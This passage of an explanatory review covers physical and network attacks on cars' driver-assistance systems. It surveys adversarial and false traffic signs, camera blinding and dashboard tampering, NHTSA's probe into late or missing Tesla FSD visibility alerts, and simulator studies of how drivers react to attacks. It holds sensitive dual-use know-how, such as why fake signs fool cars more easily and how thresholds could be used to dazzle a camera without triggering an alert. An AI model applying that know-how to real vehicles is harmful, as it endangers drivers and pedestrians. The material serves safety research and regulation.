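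In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether those attacks work on cars sold to the public. They used the three published methods with the best record of working on unfamiliar software to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four recent car models. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits. They ran each of the 30 combinations of attack and car function three times.

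Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed every time. The other two succeeded every time, and both hid the stop sign from the same car, whose speed-limit recognition was unaffected. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, never worked on any of the four cars, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial vehicle.

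The attacks seem to have failed because production software differs from the software that the attackers tested them on. Poor copying doesn't explain the failure. Wang and colleagues had to recreate all three methods because none of the original code was public, but in earlier tests on research software, one of their versions did as well as the original, one slightly worse and one considerably better.

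Wang and colleagues tested the cars only at 5 mph, in bright sunshine, on the roof of a car park, and an attack that succeeds one time in ten could fail in all three runs. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. But that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

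If such an attack did work, the dashboard would give the driver little help. The three cars that recognise speed limits display a new limit only as they pass the sign, so if a sign were hidden from the car, the old limit would presumably stay on the display. The driver can still read the sign through the windscreen, so the attack matters to drivers who rely on the display or whose car adjusts its speed to the limit it has read.

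### Why a false sign is easier than a hidden one

While investigating the many failures, Wang and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory and cleared it, or displayed the new limit, only when they reached the place where it had stood.

A car with such a memory needs to recognise a sign only once. To hide the sign, an attacker must therefore defeat the software at every moment when it might recognise it, all the way along the approach. To invent a sign, the attacker needs to succeed at a single moment. Suppose the car gets ten chances to recognise a sign, and an attack has the same, independent probability of success at each of them, *p*. The hiding attack then works with probability *p*¹⁰ and the false sign with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. With invented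 values for *p*:

| Success at each chance | Hidden sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | almost never | 65% |
| **50%** | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| **90%** | 35% | almost always |

Successive camera frames are not independent, so the real contrast will be less extreme. Wang and colleagues developed this argument more fully. When they took the memory into account, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from roughly 50–90% by the usual measure to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with complete knowledge of the software.

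Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The car without it resisted all six attacks that the researchers tried on it, and the only car that an attack defeated had memory. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor.

If the argument is right, false signs should fool production cars more often than attempts to hide real ones, and a newer test supports this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that software recognises as traffic signs. They tested the pictures on cars from two leading brands, using two types of sign. Overall, the cars recognised the pictures as real signs in 97% of trials.

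This doesn't contradict the earlier failures, because Wang and colleagues used older methods to hide real signs, whereas Ma and colleagues used a new one to create false signs. On the two production brands, the attack counted as successful if the car recognised a false sign. In a simulation, the attack always caused an unnecessary emergency stop, while earlier methods never did.

This is stranger for the driver than the projected sign of 2019, because a stop sign or new speed limit appears on the dashboard with nothing visible on the road to explain it. There are few later results on production cars. The 2026 studies described in the previous section mainly used simulators, recorded scenes and a small research vehicle.

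### Tampering with messages and displays

The components of a modern car exchange data and commands over shared internal networks. Camera units use these networks to report what they detect, and fault alerts travel over them to the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel. Someone who gets into these networks can interfere with driver assistance without deceiving a sensor.

Well before the experiments on Tesla's sensors, researchers had shown that an attacker who controlled almost any electronic unit in a car could falsify the instrument panel, disable the brakes or stop the engine, according to Yan and colleagues. Petit and colleagues mention another study in which experimenters manipulated a car's warning lights and airbag control. One pair of attackers took physical control of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee from a distance.

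*Free-Fall*, by Nie, Liu and Du, reports that a research team at the Chinese technology company Tencent broke into a Tesla Model S over a wireless connection in September 2016, both while the car was parked and while it was being driven. The team compromised the instrument cluster, the large central screen and the gateway that links the car's internal networks.

A driver would look for a warning about a blinded camera on the car's screens. An attacker who controls them could in principle suppress a true alert, display a false one, or show a speed limit that no camera has read. Even if the car correctly detects that a sensor is degraded, the warning has to pass through equipment that the attacker controls. The driver then has only the road and the feel of the car to go by. Ransomware on the display, by contrast, works only if the driver sees it.

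Tampering can also begin outside the car. Deng and colleagues describe attacks on the online services that keep detailed maps up to date. An attacker can report vehicles that don't exist, which makes a clear road look congested, or alter the traffic information that real vehicles send. A car that receives the map then has wrong information, even though all its sensors and its internal network are working properly.

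The hacks of the Tesla and the Jeep exploited weaknesses in specific software from about ten years ago, so current models may not have the same weaknesses. The hacks still show that a dashboard without warnings is good evidence of working sensors only if nobody has tampered with the dashboard.

### Deliberate interference on public roads

Almost everything above comes from researchers who attacked their own equipment or a car in their possession. In January 2020, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues wrote in *Phantom of the ADAS* that such attacks "have not yet been encountered in the wild", which they attributed to the attacker's risk of being identified. That statement is more than six years old and doesn't rule out attacks since then.

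The reason they gave may also be weaker now. Their billboard demonstration did not need anyone to stand beside the road, and a picture that passes for graffiti attracts less suspicion than a laser. Other obstacles remain. Wenyuan Xu, one of the researchers behind the 2016 tests, said that only "very highly motivated attackers, with budgets" could carry them out, according to Futurism. Petit and colleagues used cheap parts, so aiming may be a bigger obstacle than money. Modas and colleagues conclude that attacks with devices depend on the vehicle's speed, the range and the attacker's precision. Li and colleagues note that experiments with a stationary sensor and a stationary attacker often do not account for how hard it is to aim at a moving car.

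A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that attacks don't happen. If someone dazzles a Tesla's camera, the driver sees the same message as when the sun is low and has no reason to call the police. A phantom image on a billboard disappears before the driver can look for it. A driver who dents a bumper because a parking sensor was jammed may blame the car or themselves. Stickers on a stop sign, by contrast, stay in place and can be photographed. Since glare, dirt and stray echoes cause the same symptoms without an attacker, a driver who gets a camera alert today should probably suspect the weather or a dirty windscreen first.

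## Do cars on the road warn drivers in time when their cameras cannot see?

At least one widely used system has failed to warn drivers in time when its cameras could not see. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route on city streets as well as motorways. It is a Level 2 feature, which means the driver must supervise it throughout, and it relies on cameras alone. The US regulator NHTSA is investigating nine crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency has reviewed, FSD gave no alert or gave one only immediately before the impact.

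These crashes involved weather, dust and sunlight, not attackers. But a car that someone has blinded on purpose depends on the same software to detect the problem and the same alerts to tell the driver.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four Teslas had crashed after entering areas of poor visibility with FSD engaged. One struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly caused an injury. The car in the fatal crash was a 2021 Model Y and the others were Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* (CarComplaints.com).

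On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded that evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The documents closing the evaluation and opening the analysis are both again titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). An engineering analysis involves deeper technical testing and is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall. It typically takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, so this one could run until September 2027.

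By then the number of crashes had grown to nine, with one death and one injury. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. The analysis now includes the 2025 and 2026 model years and covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.41 million. The estimate counts cars equipped with FSD, whether or not their alerts are known to have failed.

NHTSA also changed its description of the problem. In 2024 it described a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility, which could mean poor driving or a poor warning. By 2026 it described a failure of FSD's degradation detection to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver. A Level 2 car may meet fog that it cannot handle, but it needs to tell the driver when that happens.

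### No alert, or one too late

NHTSA does not report how many alerts were missing or late, or how many seconds it means by "immediately". A driver who gets no alert has only the view through the windscreen to go by. If the alert comes very late, the car has detected the problem, but the driver learns of it at about the moment the hazard comes into sight.

Tesla's responses also helped NHTSA identify more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), its latest letter to Tesla, adds that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD's ability to detect hazards had deteriorated, or that they were responsible for avoiding the collision.

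The nine crashes cannot show how often FSD warns drivers in time, because a timely alert tends to prevent the crash that would have brought the case to NHTSA's attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that glare blinded FSD's cameras 100,000 times and FSD warned the driver properly in all but ten cases. NHTSA might then receive up to ten crash reports, each showing a late or missing alert, even though the system almost always worked. To estimate the failure rate, NHTSA would also need data on the drives that ended safely.

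The count of crashes may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automated reporting system receives nothing if a crash destroys the equipment that transmits the car's data, so the most severe crashes may be the easiest to miss.

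### A low sun compared with a laser

A strong beam affects a camera much as low sun does, so a system that can fail to detect glare from low sun could plausibly fail to detect a steady beam too. The crashes are therefore indirect evidence that a car blinded by a beam may not always warn its driver. An attack may be easier to detect than weather, though, because switching on a lamp changes the image more abruptly than thickening fog does.

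Low sun dazzles the driver as well as the camera, and fog hides the road from both. But a narrow beam aimed at a camera may leave the driver with a clear view, so a driver who is watching the road might see the stopped lorry unaided. A missing alert would then be less dangerous than it was in these crashes.

None of this applies to false road signs or adversarial patches, which leave the image sharp.

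### Tesla's update and its claim about glare

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. NHTSA gives these dates but does not say that the report prompted the update.

Tesla later analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it at the time. An earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it, and even if the update had prevented all three, the other six would still have happened. NHTSA is concerned about the updated system as well as the original one. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

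Tesla's other answer is a technique it calls "direct photon-counting". On an earnings call in April 2025, it described this as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras. The name suggests software that works from the raw brightness measured at each pixel instead of from a processed picture. Such a method could preserve detail that ordinary processing discards in very bright areas, but it could not recover detail from a pixel that has already reached the maximum brightness it can record. It would also do little about fog or dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the lens.

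NHTSA has asked Tesla whether photon counting eliminates the effects of glare or only reduces them, which cars have it, and, for each crash, whether it would have improved FSD's response. These questions are sensible because a fix for glare would not explain the crashes in fog and dust.

Tesla also defends FSD with its overall safety record. It reports a major collision about every 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD engaged, compared with about every 2.1 million miles in Teslas driven manually with features such as automatic emergency braking, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). Even if that comparison is fair, FSD could have a good overall record and still warn drivers poorly, because dense fog and blinding sun make up a small share of driving and supervising drivers prevent some crashes themselves.

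The investigation has also reopened the argument over radar, which Tesla began dropping in 2021. NHTSA has demanded all the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that Tesla's own analysis found that radar detects situations that cameras miss, but this is a guess, because the document is unpublished.

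Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave a different account in private messages to Electrek's editor. He accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar did more harm than good. The crashes are some evidence for using radar, because FSD lost or missed vehicles ahead in glare and fog, where radar can still measure distance. The evidence is not conclusive, because NHTSA has published no comparison with Teslas that still used radar in the same conditions.

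### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

In one of the 24 numbered requests in its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks how long the car takes to move from one step to the next for each visibility condition that makes FSD disengage. The answers would help to separate the possible causes of a late alert.

| Interval | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| **From the moment the fog, dust or glare comes into view until the car recognises it** | How slow or insensitive the detector is |
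| **From recognition until the alert** | How long the software holds the alert back |
| **From recognition until the decision to stay engaged or disengage** | How long the car keeps driving on poor images before deciding |
| **From the alert until disengagement** | How much notice the driver gets before the automation stops |

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that glare sets in six seconds before a car would hit a stopped lorry. A car with a slow detector might take five seconds to recognise the glare, then alert the driver immediately. A car with a cautious alert rule might recognise the glare after one second but wait four more before alerting the driver. Either way, the driver gets one second's notice, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres. Tesla could shorten the wait by changing a setting, though this would cause more false alarms. A slow detector would need retraining or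 better images.

NHTSA also asks what the car does with its brakes and steering at or before disengagement, and how far away FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. These answers matter because an alert is not always enough. A car at 100 km/h needs about 83 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared. If fog cuts the detection range to 50 metres, the car can stop in time for a stationary obstacle only if it is travelling at about 73 km/h or less. Slowing down as visibility falls therefore gives both the system and the driver more time.

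For every crash, NHTSA wants the speed at impact, the time between the last visibility alert and the crash, and the number of alerts of each type. It had asked for most of this in its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). Both letters include a category for "non-driver facing" alerts, which the car generates but does not show to the driver. If Tesla's records contain such an alert well before a crash, the car detected the visibility problem in time but failed to tell the driver.

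NHTSA counts a crash as relevant if FSD was active at any point in the 15 seconds before impact, so a crash stays in the data even if FSD disengaged just beforehand.

NHTSA also asks about two parts of the software, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, it requests the true and false positives, the true and false negatives, and the threshold that Tesla chose. It also asks how many of the training and test images show fog, glare or dust. A detector can score well overall and still miss most dust clouds if its test data contain few of them.

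NHTSA appears to suspect, but has not found, that Tesla accepted more missed detections to reduce false alarms. It asks about every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections in poor visibility, along with the needless braking or slowing they caused. Tesla must describe any effect each change had on the rate of missed detections.

### The alert that lost its chime

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why, and whether the company studied how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. The agency has also asked whether drivers can swipe visibility alerts away or turn them off.

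A chime can alert a driver who is checking a mirror or looking at a phone, but a silent message works only if the driver looks at the screen. In a Model 3 or Model Y, that screen is in the middle of the dashboard, not behind the steering wheel. Yellow usually means caution on a dashboard, while red means something more urgent. A driver squinting into low sun could easily miss a silent yellow message or decide that it can wait.

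Softening the alert could be reasonable, because drivers may learn to ignore a loud red one if it often appears when FSD is working well and they can see a clear road. Tesla may have reasoned this way, but it has not made its reasons public. The change cannot have contributed to the fatal crash, which happened the year before. NHTSA's letter does not give the month of the change, so it is unclear how many of the other crashes came afterwards.

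In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 US vehicles because Autopilot's controls were not enough to prevent misuse, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The remedy included more prominent visual alerts. The following April, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes after the update. The recall concerned drivers who failed to supervise Autopilot, so it did not fix or test FSD's alerts about poor camera visibility.

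What drivers have heard about the system can also affect how seriously they take an alert. NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla does tell drivers, in a footnote on its website, that they must actively supervise FSD. But a driver who has seen only these claims may take "FSD Degraded" to mean that the car is handling a minor problem.

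Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Tesla about a function that promoted FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy. She warned that it could encourage drivers to rely too much on a partial system. A driver who relied on it that much would be among the least likely to notice a silent message.

Version 15 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software adds a quiet mode that reduces visual and audible notifications, according to Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, a Turkish news report. It is unclear whether this affects visibility alerts. The new version also monitors driver attention less strictly in faster driving profiles and makes camera-based monitoring available to more drivers wearing hats or sunglasses, according to UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*.

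### Tesla's replies to NHTSA

Much of Tesla's side of the case is secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first reply confidential "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and that hostile people could use them to smear Tesla's brand. A later reply has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

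Tesla could also have argued in that request that disclosing the exact thresholds would let someone try to dazzle a camera just weakly enough to avoid an alert. That risk is a reason to withhold the settings, but not to withhold how many seconds' notice drivers received before each crash.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The deadline moved to 23 September for the material on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes, the full list of driver alerts and the changes that reduced false braking. The August deadline still applied to the intervals, the counts of true and false detections, and the reasons for the yellow alert.

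No public version of these answers has been found. In its October 2026 overview, Digital Trends lists the engineering analysis but reports no recall or closure.

### Evidence on other carmakers

There is little public evidence on how carmakers other than Tesla warn drivers when cameras cannot see, and fewer reported crashes would not show that their alerts work better. Tesla accounts for the large majority of crashes reported to NHTSA involving Level 2 systems, but Teslarati notes that this is partly because its cars cover far more miles with assistance on.

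Extra sensors make the comparison harder still. A car whose radar keeps working in glare could avoid a crash even if its camera alert came too late, so the late alert would not show up in crash reports.

The closest track evidence is the radar test by Stowe and colleagues. One car was slow to report a fault, which showed that cars that don't rely on cameras alone can also give late sensor alerts. But the researchers left the cameras uncovered, so the test did not measure how quickly those cars would report glare or fog.

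NHTSA may produce better evidence. An engineering analysis can include comparisons with other manufacturers, according to Electrek. To compare them fairly, NHTSA would have to expose cars from several makers to the same glare and fog, and record when each car alerted its driver and whether it avoided the obstacle.

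## What do drivers do when the car is under attack?

In the few experiments that have exposed drivers to an attack, most drivers noticed that something was wrong, but few suspected an attack and many let the car keep driving. Drivers were more likely to intervene when they could see a danger on the road than when a display malfunctioned. Several of these experiments tested attacks on dashboard displays rather than sensors, so their results apply only indirectly to attacks that blind or spoof sensors.

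### What people think has happened

For *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 US car owners online in 2023. They showed each participant pictures of a clean stop sign, a stop sign with an adversarial pattern, a clean road, and the same road with a patch that looks like dirt but misleads lane-keeping software. Participants did not know that two of the pictures showed attacks. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well they and a car's software could make out the sign or the lane lines, and how safely a human driver and the software would drive there.

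Participants rated the software below human drivers, and the altered pictures below the clean ones. Their average rating of the software on the altered pictures was still above the midpoint, and the dirty road worried them less than the altered sign. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people overestimate the software. That is fair for the dirty road, because in simulation the patch sends a car into oncoming traffic, but less clear for the sign. Production cars resisted nearly all the sign-hiding attacks that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried, so people who expect a car to read an altered sign may be right about the cars on sale.

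Each participant then watched one of two 11-second videos of a simulated drive. In the first, the dirty patch made the car swerve left into an oncoming truck. Of the 43 people who watched it, 28 blamed a fault or confusion in the software and 24 mentioned the state of the road. Several thought the patch was ice.

In the second video, the car failed to recognise the altered stop sign and overshot it. Of the 57 people who watched, 54 wrote that the car or its software had stopped at the sign, and only three mentioned that someone had tampered with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human drivers overshoot stop signs so often that viewers saw nothing unusual. They add that the size of the sign and the viewing angle may have made the pattern hard to see.

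On average, neither group believed that an attack had caused what they saw. A driver who mistakes the patch for ice and takes the wheel has still done the right thing. A driver who sees no reason to act is a bigger problem. After the stop-sign video, 25 of the 57 viewers gave answers suggesting they did not understand why a person would need to take over.

Of the 43 people who had watched the crash, 34 wanted the car to alert them, the most common request, and 20 wanted it to explain its decisions. Li, Gao and colleagues later tested such explanations in a simulator in *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*. But people who have just seen a crash will naturally ask for an alert, and their answers do not show that they would respond to one in time.

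### Noticing an attack without stopping the car

*Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks* (Aliebrahimi, 2022) reports a simulator experiment at Colorado State University on how drivers respond to cyberattacks. Twenty drivers aged 21 to 48 each made four drives of about four minutes. The simulated car had Level 2 automation, which kept it in its lane at 55 mph. The drivers knew that they had to monitor the road and take over if necessary, but not that the experiment was about cyberattacks.

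A different attack began in the last minute or so of each drive. In one drive, a bright light repeatedly covered the windscreen for five seconds at a time, hiding the road from the driver and blinding the car's sensors. After about 30 seconds, the car would hit a road worker unless the driver stopped the car. In another, the car failed to recognise a stop sign with stickers on it. In the other two, traffic lights switched between red and green every two seconds, and the car's instrument panel repeatedly went black, respectively.

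| Attack (20 drivers each) | Noticed it | Stopped the car | Noticed it but did not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bright light** | 19 | 13 | 7 |
| **Altered stop sign** | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| **Switching traffic lights** | 19 | 14 | 6 |
| **Instrument panel going black** | 19 | 0 | 19 |

Across all 80 drives, drivers stopped completely 37 times, braked without stopping eight times and changed lane once. In the other 34 drives they did nothing, which led to nine crashes, according to Aliebrahimi.

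In the most worrying result, seven people noticed a bright light that hid the road from them and still let the car drive on. Aliebrahimi attributes this to excessive trust in the automation. Even the 13 who stopped may not have been thinking of the sensors, since they could not see where they were going. A narrow beam that reached only the camera would give a driver much less reason to stop.

The stop-sign results are harder to interpret. Seven of the 15 drivers who noticed the stickers stopped, as did three of the five who had not. Those three braked when they saw that the car was not going to stop. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that watching what the car does may be more useful than spotting the tampering.

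Aliebrahimi's count of who noticed each attack may also be too high. After the stop-sign drive, for example, drivers answered a multiple-choice question about what unusual situation they had seen, and "Physical change of stop sign" was one of the four options. Picking the right answer from a list is easier than noticing the stickers at 55 mph. Drivers could also notice the stickers without suspecting an attacker. Some participants thought the problem was with the car itself, according to Peterman, in *Take the wheel or let the car drive autonomously?*, a university news article about the experiment.

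Aliebrahimi treats a full stop as the safest response to all four attacks, because an attacker had compromised the car or the road equipment. But during the instrument panel attack, the car was still driving normally, and stopping on a fast road is also risky, so the 20 drivers who carried on were not necessarily wrong. Drivers were more cautious in an earlier simulator study, where Aliebrahimi reports that half of the ten participants pulled over after a false engine warning.

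### A ransom demand and a missing turn signal

*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) compared an obvious attack with a silent failure. Both affected the car's displays, not its sensors, and the car drove properly throughout.

Thirty-seven people completed three 12-minute drives in a simulator that imitated a Level 3 car. While the car drove itself on a motorway, they did a word search on paper. In one drive, ransomware appeared on the central touchscreen as the car began to overtake. It addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin. In another, the car overtook without showing its turn signals on the touchscreen or the instrument cluster, a fault similar to one that led to a Tesla recall. Nothing went wrong in the remaining drive, and the car did not ask anyone to take over in any of the three.

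Nine of 33 drivers (27%) took over after the ransom demand and six of 32 (19%) after the turn signals failed, while nobody did so in the drive without a failure. These totals exclude recordings lost to software faults. Payre and colleagues write in their abstract that drivers took over more often after the ransomware, but the difference was not significant in their own test and could easily have arisen by chance.

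Only one of the six drivers who took over after the silent failure said they had noticed the missing signals. Payre and colleagues suggest that the lack of feedback led the others to take over without knowing exactly what was missing. This would explain why nobody took over in the drive without a failure, although six drivers are very few to support a theory.

The ransomware had a clearer effect on attention. Significantly fewer drivers returned to their word search after it than after the silent failure (24 compared with 32). *The notorious B.I.T* (2023), an eye-tracking analysis from the same experiment, found that nearly half the drivers looked at the ransom demand for more than 12 seconds. At 60 mph, a car travels about 320 metres in that time. Most drivers did not notice the missing turn signal.

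*How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers' Trust and Attitudes* (Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues, 2022) reports written answers from drivers who were shown a ransom demand. Some called it spam or a glitch, while others realised that someone had hacked the screen. Several could not tell whether the attack had also reached the driving system. One was unsure whether the system would conflict with an attempt to take back control, and another believed the attack could do nothing unless they tapped the link.

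One driver took over and crashed about four seconds after the ransom demand appeared. The car had been driving normally, so leaving the automation in control would have been safer. In the bright-light drive, however, the car would hit a road worker unless the driver took over. A driver who does not know which part of the car the attacker has reached cannot reliably decide whether to take over. Payre and colleagues propose a light and sound warning, independent of the hacked screen, to indicate whether the automation is still working.

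Steering also varied more for drivers who took over than for those who left it to the computer, which followed a script. This difference doesn't show that the attack made people drive worse. To measure the attack's effect, the experimenters would have needed to compare the drivers who took over with others who did so for some ordinary reason.

### Do visible attacks prompt more takeovers?

Almost everyone noticed the black instrument panel, but nobody stopped. Half the drivers stopped at the altered sign, although it was the attack they noticed least. These results therefore don't show that drivers take over more often when an attack is easier to see. The likely consequence of an attack seems to matter more than its visibility. Aliebrahimi suggests that so many drivers stopped for the switching traffic lights because they already knew it was dangerous to enter a junction without a steady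 green light.

Some evidence suggests that explicit warnings help. *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks* (Ban and Jeon) describes a 2023 experiment by F. Zhang and colleagues in which drivers using Level 2 automation faced false sirens, false dashboard warnings and unintended lane changes. Drivers who received explicit audio and visual warnings looked at the display and the road more often and braked sooner. Those who faced silent manipulation reacted later or not at all.

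In their own experiment, published in 2025, Ban and Jeon made every attack visible. They put 45 drivers in a simulated Level 4 car, which does not need a driver to watch the road. One group had no other task, the second typed on a laptop, and the third typed while playing a spoken word game. Each driver received six attack messages, each with a two-second beep. Three were about attacks that affected safety, such as a false reading from the speed sensor, and three were about attacks that did not, such as someone resending the driver's old text messages.

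On average, drivers with no other task pressed a pedal 3.8 seconds after a message appeared. The typists took about 4.6 seconds, with or without the word game. Drivers responded no faster to the safety messages than to the others, although they reported slightly more effort. On questions about the road scene, drivers with no other task scored 84%, compared with about 30% for the two typing groups.

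Drivers had to press the pedal in response to every message, whatever its content, so these times measure how quickly they acknowledged an alert, not how quickly they regained safe control. The low scores suggest that a driver can press a pedal promptly without knowing what is on the road. In a Level 2 car, where the driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time, the scores ought to be closer to those of the first group.

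An attack can also do harm by taking up too much of the driver's attention. According to Ban and Jeon's review, He and colleagues (2024) found that distracting attacks that imposed a high mental load made drivers brake later and stray further from their lane. A warning that takes a long time to read could have a similar effect.

### Training, warnings and knowledge of cybersecurity

In *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* (2022), Parker, Zhang and colleagues divided 32 drivers aged 18 to 26 into four groups, which received training, warnings, both or neither. The training lasted about ten minutes and covered the dangers of attacks on vehicles and how to respond.

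After a normal drive, all participants experienced the same three events in the same order. The first was a siren with no emergency vehicle. The second was a beep and two false warning lights. In the third, an experimenter took control of the car and repeatedly changed lanes. None of these events imitated an attack on a sensor. The two groups that received warnings got a spoken message and an image about five seconds after each event began.

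Trained drivers were much more likely to pull over. Compared with drivers who had neither training nor warnings, their odds of pulling over, converted from the published statistics, were about 6.6 times as high with training alone and about 52 times as high with both. These figures are very imprecise because each group had only about eight people. The 95% ranges run from roughly 2 to 24 and from 6 to 480. Even the lower limits show higher odds with training, but the ranges are too wide to conclude that adding warnings multiplied the benefit of training by eight.

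The warnings alone attracted drivers' attention but did not reliably change what they did. Parker and colleagues conclude that the warnings need improvement. The wording may explain part of the result. The messages about the siren and the false warning lights told drivers that their "comfort and convenience" might suffer and that they might be distracted, but did not ask them to do anything. Only the message about the lane changes told them to slow down and prepare to pull over.

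The training result also needs some caution because one of the practice questions asked what drivers would do if the car changed lanes by itself, which happened to them later in the session. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow a fresh instruction, but not that they would remember it a year later. In the siren scenario, drivers who pulled over were responding normally to what sounded like an ambulance or police car. Some waited for the sound to stop, drove on, and pulled over again when it returned.

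Ban and Jeon describe a 2024 study with the same four conditions by another group, also led by a Wang. Trained drivers scanned the road more often and braked in good time, while some of those who received only warnings ignored or misread them. Because the designs match, this study may not be fully independent of Parker's work.

*Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks* (Petkac, 2026) reports that, in a simulator, trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily than untrained drivers, who had completed a placebo programme. This is a stronger comparison than one with drivers who had completed no programme, because the difference is less likely to have come merely from spending time on a lesson.

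The evidence that general knowledge of cybersecurity helps is less certain. Aliebrahimi found that drivers who knew terms such as "spoofing", or considered firewalls and encryption important, tended to score higher on situation awareness. The thesis compares seven survey items with the scores from four drives. Seven of those 28 comparisons were statistically significant, more than the one or two expected by chance, but with 20 participants some of the subgroups must have been tiny.

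Those scores also came from only four questions after each drive, some of them about details such as the colour of the vehicle behind. The thesis doesn't compare drivers' knowledge with whether they stopped. According to Ban and Jeon, however, a 2023 article by Aliebrahimi and Miller, the thesis supervisor, found that drivers who knew more about cybersecurity took over sooner. People who know these terms may differ in other ways, such as being more interested in technology, so the link doesn't prove that teaching the terms would make anyone a safer driver, and there is better evidence for teaching drivers what to do.

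### Trust after an attack

Trust seems to fall mainly when people see an attack do harm. In the online survey, people who had watched the car hit a truck trusted the software less than those who had watched it overshoot a stop sign, and the gap widened as the survey went on.

Payre's group published conflicting results on trust. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* reports that trust fell after both failures, especially after the ransomware. In *Under pressure*, neither of the two main questionnaires showed a significant overall change. Drivers who took over reported less trust than those who did not, perhaps because people with little trust are quicker to take over, or because a stressful takeover reduces trust.

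There is little evidence on whether drivers' trust recovers after an attack. Ban and Jeon report that Lim and colleagues (2024) gave drivers a successful, attack-free drive after an attack on a simulated Level 3 car and found that trust remained lower. One good drive gives drivers little reason to regain trust. A lasting drop is not necessarily a problem, since drivers should trust the car less if the weakness is still there.

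The carmaker's behaviour may also affect trust. Marcinkiewicz and Morgan, in *The Effects of Cyber Readiness and Response on Human Trust*, showed people an animated drive in which a self-driving car completed several manoeuvres before suffering an unspecified attack. Trust dropped immediately. According to Ban and Jeon, participants' trust then varied with what they learned about how the company had prepared and responded. Because the participants were watching a video, the experiment measured their opinion of the company and its car, not their willingness to take their hands off the wheel.

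### Small samples and drivers who expect trouble

Even the clearest percentages in these experiments are rough estimates. Thirteen of 20 drivers (65%) stopped for the bright light, but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The drivers' average age was also only 20 in Parker's experiment and 25 in Ban and Jeon's, so the results may not apply to people who have been driving for decades.

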